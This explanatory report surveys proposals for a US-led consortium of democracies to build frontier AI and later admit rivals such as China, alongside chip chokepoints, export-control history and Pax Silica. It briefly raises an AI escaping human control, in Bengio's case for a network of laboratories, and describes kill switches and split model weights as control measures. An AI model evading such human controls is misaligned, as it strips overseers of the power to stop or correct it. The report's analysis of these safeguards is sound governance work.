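# Building frontier AI through a consortium of democracies that admits rivals later

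## What is the idea, and what must a reader know to judge it?

A consortium of democracies for frontier AI is a proposed arrangement in which the United States and a group of allied governments would build the most advanced artificial intelligence as a single joint project, then admit other countries, possibly including China. Nobody has set one up. The proposals differ considerably in detail but share three steps. First, the countries whose companies control the supply of AI chips pool their money, researchers and computing power. Second, that advantage puts their project far enough ahead that no outsider can catch up, at least for a while. Third, the founders open membership under rules they have already written.

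*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most concrete version of the plan. It comes from Forethought, a research group that works on the arrival of very advanced AI, and gives two main reasons for wanting the consortium to lead. A project without close competitors could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its place. Oversight by several governments would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into an AI-enabled dictatorship. The invitation for outsiders to join takes effect once the founders are already ahead, but outsiders have to decide well before then whether to count on it.

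### The vocabulary

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a fixed threshold, reached when AI can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Forethought adds that AGI must do this work more cheaply than human experts, but acknowledges that many people use a much less demanding definition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

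An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI does the work of improving AI, with each better system speeding up work on the next. Forethought imagines developers becoming 100,000 times more efficient in their use of computing power within a year. Much of the three-step plan depends on whether something like this happens. An explosion could turn a head start of a few months into a gap that would once have taken decades to open. Without one, a three-year lead amounts to no more than three years, and a rival can spend them copying what the leader did.

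Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, and specialised chips supply most of it. Analysts often count it in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, but the weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A thief would still need chips to run it on a large scale, but one theft could wipe out a lead that cost the founders hundreds of billions of dollars. This is why proposals for a joint project focus so heavily on security.

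### Who controls the chips

Governments can control compute more easily than they can control talent or data. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that chips are physical objects, so officials can track where they are and who owns them, and that very few companies can make the best ones. An advanced AI chip goes through five main steps before it is used.

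The first is design, where American companies dominate. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon, using lithography machines that project the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that can produce it (O'Keefe, 2024, *Chips for Peace*). Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom supply other equipment, silicon wafers or essential intellectual property.

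Fabrication, the step that prints the chips, happens overwhelmingly in Taiwan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory.

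High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Only three companies make it in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory makes up about two thirds of what the leading American designers spend on chip components. All three makers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027.

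Most finished AI chips go into data centres in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage with so few suppliers that they can cut others off. Making a frontier chip requires all of them, and nobody can quickly replace a missing one, so a country that controls a single step can hold up production.

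This has already affected China at two steps. China was a major buyer of high-bandwidth memory until late 2024, when new American export controls (legal limits on selling or transferring a technology abroad) blocked almost all sales to it. SMIC, the country's leading chip factory, cannot buy the advanced lithography machines, and fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. The combined effect is large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

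The power to exclude is real, but it is divided among several countries, weakened by smuggling and probably temporary. No country controls every step of chip production. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment, and some of those allies' firms depend heavily on Chinese customers. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute China had. Washington has not always wanted to use its full power, either. In December 2025 it announced plans to approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes as the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever cleared for that market. Epoch expects China to have its own advanced lithography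 machines only after 2030. That gives the founders some years, which may be enough only if AGI comes soon.

The most concentrated step in the supply chain is in Taiwan, which China claims as its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making China more likely to join.

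### Four arrangements that people confuse

There are at least four kinds of plan for "international cooperation on AI", and an argument for one often fails for another. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask who trains frontier AI once the plan is in force.

In a joint laboratory, a single project builds the frontier AI. Several governments fund and oversee it, and they agree to stop comparable training elsewhere on their territory. They may hire a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to do the technical work. The membership can vary. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) contrasts a coalition of democracies that tries to reach superintelligence first with forms of cooperation that include China, including a single international project.

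In a club with common safety rules, many developers keep building AI and competing with each other. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* is the clearest example. Each member regulates the AI companies on its own soil to a shared standard, members that profit most from AI share the benefits with those that would otherwise miss out, and together they keep chips and dangerous models away from states that refuse the rules. The club has no shared AI system for anyone to control. A new member therefore gains market access and a say over standards, but not the stake in the most powerful AI in existence that it would gain by joining a joint laboratory.

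An export-control coalition does less than either. Its members coordinate what they sell and to whom, but each sets its own AI policy at home. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI, chip and mineral supply chains, is roughly of this kind. Ten states signed its declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology in November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Phillips-Robins and colleagues want allies to go further and build data centres and secure supplies together, but they also envisage "a loose network of partners" with no formal international structure.

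Under a treaty to halt development, nobody trains more advanced systems. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications in use. Under a joint laboratory, most of the world would also give up frontier training, but the laboratory's members would keep advancing. A government outside the laboratory could therefore reasonably refuse that arrangement even if it would sign a treaty that halted everyone.

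From here on, "the consortium" means a joint laboratory in which several governments, led by the United States and its allies, build frontier AI and admit other states later. The other arrangements may still contribute to it. For instance, an export-control coalition could provide the means to exclude non-members, and safety rules could become a condition of entry.

### What an excluded state can do

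Suppose the founders announce such a project tomorrow. A state outside it has three obvious responses: join, race or attack.

A state that joined would usually be a junior member, with benefits and some votes but no power to block decisions or change the rules. If it raced instead, it would put more into its own frontier AI. It could build chips at home, smuggle in foreign ones, steal model weights, or save time by skipping safety work.

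Hendrycks and colleagues predict that any state's bid for sole dominance in AI will meet sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this standoff requires security at the leading projects to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet poor enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. Strikes on data centres have a precedent in Iran's war with the United States. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain.

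Those strikes came in the middle of a war, whereas the worry about the consortium is that it might start one. A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack is on the way. Bombing a half-finished AI project would nearly always be preventive, and Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into such an attack. The difference affects what could reassure the attacker. A government that fears an imminent attack may relax if its rival visibly stands down its forces. That would do little to reassure a government that fears the balance of power in five years, because it is worried about what its rival will be able to do, whatever that rival intends today.

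Scher and colleagues would permit narrowly targeted airstrikes, as a last resort, against a state that kept building superintelligence in defiance of their proposed treaty. A consortium might itself come to accept such strikes against a state that raced it, in order to protect its monopoly.

An excluded state's fourth option is to wait. It can use whatever AI it can buy, strengthen its defences and see whether the founders succeed. RAND has sketched a similar strategy for the United States, called "AGI Rideout", which puts resilience and countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. An outsider could adopt much of the same reasoning. Forethought's proposal would reward waiting by giving a share of the profits and access to some of the project's models to any "country in good standing", meaning a non-member that refrains from frontier training and aggression.

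The state can instead build a rival bloc. China has made a start with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that middle powers might form their own coalitions if Washington does not lead one. Even a bloc that doesn't reach the frontier gives its members a stronger position in bargaining over the founders' terms, because they have an alternative if they reject the offer.

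Few outsiders have all five choices. The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and most other countries have far less. They could hardly race alone, so their realistic options are to join, wait or find partners. China has its own chip industry and frontier developers, as well as the military means to attack, so it could take any of the five paths or several at once. It might negotiate over membership while Huawei builds chips as fast as it can, and the founders would struggle to tell whether China was negotiating sincerely or trying to gain time.

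## What do the main proposals specify?

The founders' choice of plan determines what an outsider would be bargaining over. Writers have published at least six plans since 2023, and the plans differ on points as basic as whether there would be one laboratory, several or none.

### One laboratory or many

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made the most sweeping proposal, a single institution with the sole legal right to develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. States would create it by treaty. Each signatory would order the cloud-computing companies on its soil to block any training run above a set size, and the signatories would monitor one another.

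The suggested training limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would perform that many in about seven hours. The limit would fall over time, because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same ability. A state that never signed would have no legal duty to comply, so the plan adds export controls. Signatories would withhold AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them from non-signatories and from any signatory that cheated.

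The laboratory would be slow by design. It would start from models about as capable as the best of 2023, try to rebuild them in a form that researchers could prove safe, and move on to stronger ones only if that worked. Its first products would be narrow scientific tools, for medicine and other fields, which the members could share at almost no extra cost. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the laboratory in a neutral country and keep its sensitive systems air-gapped from outside networks. They suggest Singapore, which has strong relations with both Washington and Beijing. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that its researchers would not have to race competitors.

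MAGIC also differs from most later plans in its possible founders. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it, together with a first group of supporters. They also describe a smaller beginning, in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development would ban such development at home, then turn their national bans into a treaty.

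Whoever starts MAGIC would have to commit early and credibly to letting every other country take part. The paper doesn't explain what would make such a commitment credible, and it doesn't address political feasibility. It acknowledges that openness conflicts with security, and proposes letting every willing state join the ban but only a vetted group of experts join the research. A country could therefore be a full member of MAGIC without having access to its laboratory.

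In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposed a network of laboratories spread across several democratic countries. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, worries that if a single project produced an AI that escaped human control, nothing of comparable power would exist to oppose it. He also worries that if one democracy held the best systems and then ceased to be a democracy, everyone else would be at risk.

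The labs in the network would be independent nonprofits, funded mostly by governments, whose only task would be to build AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid any use of the technology to gain military or economic dominance. They would share their findings with each other but keep much of this work secret from everyone else, since an attacker can study a published defence. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for the whole network and might pool computing power and part of the funding.

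Bengio's proposed network of laboratories would not have a monopoly. He also wants AI to be regulated, but the laboratories' safety depends on there being several of them, and the plan doesn't require outsiders to stop training. It also doesn't give rivals a way to join. Non-democracies would deal with the network through a separate global body, perhaps linked to the United Nations, that sets safety rules for all countries. China could expect to receive some of the safety methods but would not take part in the research behind them.

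Bengio has since backed a plan that leaves out the United States as well. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which lists him among its 29 authors, urges "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources of their own, to build frontier models together. It argues that a country that buys American or Chinese AI depends on a supplier that can cut it off, while one that declines to buy falls behind.

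The bridge powers would start from a weak position. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States together had about a third as much AI compute as China. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster that runs it $20.6 billion. They are more hopeful about talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The blueprint offers America's allies an alternative to accepting Washington's terms. That alternative is poor at present, but it could still help them get better terms.

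### Shared rules and no laboratory

*Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe's club with common safety rules, asks states to make three commitments.

The first is safety regulation. Members would require companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release. Members would also agree on rules for whether and how companies may release dangerous models. Each member could decide for itself how to treat models that add nothing meaningful to the risk of global catastrophe.

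The second commitment is benefit-sharing. O'Keefe lists subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash as possible forms, and thinks the recipients should take the lead in deciding what they want. His main worry is that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips or the model weights, in which case benefit-sharing would equip the states that the rest of the scheme tries to restrain.

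The third commitment, nonproliferation, means keeping high-risk systems from non-members, which would be done mainly through export controls. At first these might resemble a new COCOM, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. They could later extend to cloud computing and model weights. More speculatively, exported chips might carry hardware that blocks certain uses.

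O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI companies directly. A central organisation would therefore issue standards, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear safety, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would assess each other, and the strongest members would use intelligence and diplomacy against those that broke the standards. A state that kept breaking them could be expelled, which would end its access to frontier chips and software.

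O'Keefe says the approach in *Chips for Peace* works best when private companies build the AI and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments may be more lenient with their own AI projects. A joint laboratory would depart from this division of roles, because the governments regulating it would also own it. A consortium that adopted *Chips for Peace* as its rules would need someone other than its member governments to inspect the laboratory.

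Membership would be open to most states that accept all three commitments. America's democratic allies in Asia and Europe would form the core, but O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China succeeded in building its own chip industry, he writes, the scheme would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted". By that reasoning, building its own chip industry would be China's surest way to gain admission.

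### Win first, negotiate afterwards

*Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is closer to a forecast than a proposal. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a coalition of democracies to form around the effort.

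An inner alliance within the coalition would build superintelligence together. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory founded in London. Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO and other close democratic allies would contribute their industry. The giant computing clusters would be in the United States.

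The alliance would offer countries outside it a deal modelled on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread civilian nuclear technology. Countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on military uses would share in the peaceful benefits, and the alliance would promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. Non-democracies could also accept, but this would not make them members of the alliance.

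In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States "will decisively win". China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. He argues that this could avert a feverish standoff and prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western project. He rejects an earlier deal as unstable because, if a lead of a few months is decisive, each side will be tempted to break the agreement in secret and will fear that the other already has.

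The coordinated coalition of democracies that Aschenbrenner forecast did not exist as of May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The review found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure were holding up, but that his political predictions had mostly failed or been contradicted by events. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions of dollars he forecast, and export controls had loosened. Some of his predicted dates had not yet arrived.

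Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* but said less about institutions. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would aim for a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

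The coalition would use its lead to build military superiority and to offer the benefits of AI to an ever wider group of countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to accept the bargain too, giving up the competition to receive the benefits "and not fight a superior foe". Amodei names no founding states and describes no joint laboratory or voting rule, so companies would presumably go on building AI in close cooperation with their governments. Max Tegmark, a physicist and prominent critic of the AI race, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the whole strategy is fundamentally flawed and bad for American security.

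By January 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on containment. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that a coalition of the United States and its democratic allies with an advantage in powerful AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He opposed selling China any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. He said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with bioweapons as a possible exception, though he also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI for repression. He ranked democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of likely abusers, after the Chinese Communist Party, and an entente with no internal checks does not address the risk of abuse by its own members.

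In September, Amodei changed his advice on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to win by scaling quickly. A freelance policy adviser took the essay to mean that collaborating with China would give the United States and its allies more time. In a letter that The Straits Times published as *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), he complained that Amodei's description of China as a "grave danger" left little room for such collaboration.

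### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan, Intelsat for AGI, is the only one of the six with a draft treaty. Its name and provisional terms come from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases the plan on the idea that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions to secure most of the benefits of an international project, and that the United States can make the other decisions day to day.

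Forethought's proposal gives precise numbers, which follow, but its author is sure that many of the specifics are wrong and published them to give others something concrete to criticise. He calls his support for the project tentative and doesn't currently plan to take the research further.

Nine states would found the organisation. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought hopes the eight smaller founders would join together before approaching the United States, since this would strengthen their bargaining position.

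The founders do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the chips. The draft treaty invites it to join later under the name "Chinese Taipei", along with China and the European Union. China is not a founder because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it.

Members would buy equity, which would determine their share of both profits and votes. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. If each paid in proportion to its equity, the United States would contribute about three and a half times as much as the other founders combined. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally (so Malta would receive as much as India) and half according to population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages to help pay for each successive training run. Later members could buy it, as could companies and individuals,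 who would receive profits but no votes.

No member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's permission. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's. A cluster that would reach MAGIC's limit in seven hours would need nine or ten months to reach this one. To get permission, a member would have to accept oversight that showed the new model could not do a meaningful part of AI research by itself. The organisation could adjust the limit as the science changed.

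The monopoly covers only skill at AI research, the one ability that could set off an intelligence explosion, so a member could in principle still train a very large model for, say, forecasting or medicine. Whether a model can excel at those and remain poor at AI research is an open technical question, and Forethought is unsure of the answer.

**Who builds the AI.** The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Governments could help by promising to buy huge numbers of chips in advance and by clearing the way for power plants. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for a lead big enough to let the developers pause and restart development, whereas MAGIC would give up speed from the beginning. This may not be possible for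 long, because on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and finding ten times that for a single project could be politically very difficult.

**Decisions.** Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need more. They include:

- which company does the work, and whether it may own and sell the results;
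- limits on the values the AI is trained to follow, for example a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person;
- when to release a model, and when to release its weights;
- which applicants to turn away, and which non-members count as in good standing;
- enforcement, and changes to the treaty itself.

Forethought gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. The summary of the plan requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), while the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference would matter a great deal to a small founder such as New Zealand, which has as much weight as the United States when founders are counted but almost none when votes are counted by equity.

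**Physical safeguards.** Half of the organisation's compute would be on American soil and half on the territory of other founders. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the organisation would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. The kill switches and the split weights are aimed at the United States. Forethought gives the example of an American government that waits until AGI exists and then tries to take full control of the data centres.

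Any government that buys equity and accepts the rules can become a member. Rejecting a state that is willing to do both counts as a major decision, so the default is to admit it. Members get everything that a country in good standing gets, plus votes, profits in proportion to their investment, and the right to buy frontier chips. Access to chips may matter most to a country that the founders had previously cut off.

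Under the draft treaty, a country is in good standing only if outsiders can verify that it has not crossed the training threshold without permission. Cyberattacks on members count as aggression. Besides its share of the profits and its access to models, a country in good standing may trade in products made with AI, and members promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing lose all AI-related trade.

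Forethought's proposed treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements required within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. One reason is that the first project to build AGI could become something like a world government, and Forethought would not want terms from 2026 to bind such a body forever.

Forethought gives several reasons the United States might agree to a joint project even though it could try to build AGI alone. Allies would share the cost, send their researchers and give American buyers priority for scarce chips. They could also threaten to withhold lithography machines, close their markets to American AI, or start their own joint project modelled on Airbus, which is roughly what Abecassis and colleagues propose. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look far-fetched today. Both the threats and the project itself would become more plausible if leaders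 believed that an intelligence explosion was close. But Forethought thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a development on the scale of electricity or the internet, which would make cost-sharing a larger part of the case.

### Which plans would let a rival in

Only Intelsat for AGI plans for later admission in any detail. It reserves shares for newcomers, lists China among the countries invited, and requires a supermajority of the founders to refuse an applicant that agrees to pay and follow the rules. MAGIC would let every country take part and might include China as a founder, but it gives no procedure for joining. *Chips for Peace* allows later admission but leaves open whether China could be admitted.

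The remaining three proposals make no provision for admitting a rival. Bengio would have non-democracies cooperate from outside. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would offer them benefits if they stop competing, while the coalition keeps control of decisions. Supporters of a consortium sometimes cite all six proposals as versions of the same idea, but only one states terms on which a rival such as China could join.

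| Proposal | Founders | What members pool | Monopoly on frontier AI | How others get in | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Perhaps the US and China with early supporters, or the US and a few others | One laboratory, its researchers and its benefits | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Sign the treaty and ban advanced training at home | Possible founder |
| Network of laboratories, by Bengio | A group of democracies | Research findings, and possibly compute and funds | No | No route for non-democracies | Outside, in contact through a global standards body |
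| *Chips for Peace*, by O'Keefe | The US and its democratic allies | Safety standards, export controls and some benefits | No; companies compete under common rules | Accept all three commitments | Open question; stronger case if it makes its own chips |
| Inner alliance, by Aschenbrenner | The US, UK, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other close allies | Scientists, chips and industry | Yes, with nonproliferation for everyone else | No route into the alliance; benefits for states that give up superintelligence | A deal once an American win is clear |
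| Entente, by Amodei | Unnamed democracies | A secure supply chain and military strength | A clear lead, perhaps temporary | Support the coalition's strategy in return for benefits | An adversary that gains by ceasing to compete |
| Intelsat for AGI, by Forethought | The Five Eyes, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Money, compute and chip supply | Yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the organisation gives permission | Buy equity and accept the rules | Invited as a non-founding member |

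## Could the chip export-control coalition become the foundation?

Most of these plans need the United States and its allies to keep advanced chips away from outsiders, which they already do to some extent. The United States wrote the first rules alone in 2022. A few allies then adopted weaker versions, and since December 2025 a wider group has gathered under the name Pax Silica. This coalition could help a consortium shut rivals out, but its members have not agreed to build AI together.

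### How the allies came to share controls

On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. An American official told Reuters that the controls would lose their effect over time unless other countries joined, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

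The Netherlands and Japan mattered most, because their companies make much of the machinery in a chip factory. Both governments announced controls in March 2023, but Japan began enforcing them only in July and the Netherlands only in September. Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

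The allied rules were also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal still let Dutch and Japanese engineers help Chinese factories make advanced chips, which Americans could not do without a licence. He also said that neither country would blacklist particular Chinese companies. Japanese and Dutch firms could therefore keep selling China goods and services that their American competitors had to withhold.

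The United States kept tightening its own rules. In October 2023 it extended them to many more chips, because Nvidia had been selling China slightly slower ones that were nearly as good for training AI. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to its blacklist.

The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 went furthest, because it set rules for the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Taiwan and all of Forethought's proposed founders, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a standard limit of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. The framework also put export controls on model weights for the first time.

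For a few months, the United States had something like a membership list for frontier compute. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. The second complaint had some force, because the middle tier included more than half of the European Union's members and five countries that Washington has since recruited into Pax Silica: Israel, India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

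### What each ally can do under its own law

An ally that wants to copy the American controls may lack the legal power to do so. CSIS compares controls on listed goods, named buyers, particular uses, and the services of a country's own citizens. The United States uses all four and can apply them to China as a whole. The main allies can all restrict advanced chips and chipmaking tools as listed goods, but most can do little beyond that.

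| Ally | What its own law can reach | What it leaves to American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Germany and other EU states | Each government can list goods on grounds of public security, as the Dutch did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. The EU cannot require it. | Blacklisting companies, except through sanctions; stopping citizens from helping Chinese chip factories |
| Japan | Listed goods, including 23 types of chipmaking equipment, under a law of 1949 | Blacklisting ordinary chip and AI companies, because its list covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
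| South Korea | Listed goods, some named buyers, and transfers of industrial technology that would hurt Korean companies | Broad controls on buyers and uses in China |
| Taiwan | Listed goods, some named buyers, and help from its citizens and firms to China's chip industry; its controls come closest to covering China as a whole | Sales by foreign companies that use Taiwanese technology |

None of these governments has an equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American law to goods made abroad. If a foreign factory uses American technology or software, or machines derived from them, the US government can require a licence for what the factory makes. The December 2024 version covers foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one American chip. It counts a chip as American if American machines helped to make it, which, according to CSIS, includes effectively every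 chip in the world.

Japan had no such rule in 2019, when it began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production of those chemicals to their subsidiaries there, which largely defeated the purpose of the control. A Dutch or German control on sales to China could fail in the same way.

Allies could instead agree on controls with one another, but their existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is poorly suited to this. Most allied export law follows the arrangement, which covers military goods and civilian goods with military uses. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. Wassenaar's founding document also forbids controls aimed at any one state. Some like-minded governments now coordinate informally outside the arrangement, an approach known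 as "Wassenaar minus one".

CSIS attributes the gap only partly to missing legal powers. The Netherlands and Japan used laws they already had, and could have used them sooner. Enforcement staff and political will also matter, and China has tried to weaken that will. Its ambassador to the Netherlands publicly warned that following Washington would have consequences. CSIS surveyed these laws in early 2025, and some may have changed since.

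In December 2024 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of South Korean memory and chipmaking equipment, while offering a possible exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. Washington can therefore enforce much of the exclusion without its partners' consent, which gives it less reason to offer them a share of control over a joint project in return.

### The Cold War precedent

The nearest historical model is COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted what its members sold to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. By the end it had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It operated for more than four decades without a treaty. Delegates met in Paris and agreed on lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods, and each government enforced the lists under its own law.

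COCOM worked by consensus, so any member could block a change to the lists. A government that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. The members approved most requests, and in the 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member. The procedure still forced a government to tell its partners about a sale beforehand and hear their objections.

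Consensus sometimes broke down. Members at first kept a stricter embargo on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and most of the others followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline by applying American law to foreign subsidiaries and to companies that used American technology under licence. Britain and France told their firms to honour the contracts, and Washington gave up within five months. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also applies American law to foreign companies that use American technology. Allied governments have mostly put up with it so far, but the pipeline dispute suggests that their tolerance depends on how much business they stand to lose.

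Controlled goods also reached the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it computer-controlled machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, using false descriptions on the export papers. The sales became public only in 1987, after the machines had been in use for years.

Export controls cost allies more today than they did under COCOM. Most COCOM members traded little with the Soviet bloc, but China is one of the largest markets for allied makers of chips and chipmaking tools, so each new control costs them sales. A consortium could also tolerate less leakage than COCOM did, since stolen model weights would help a rival far more than better propellers helped the Soviet Union.

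### What Pax Silica is

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, signed a short declaration with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that hosted Helberg in January.

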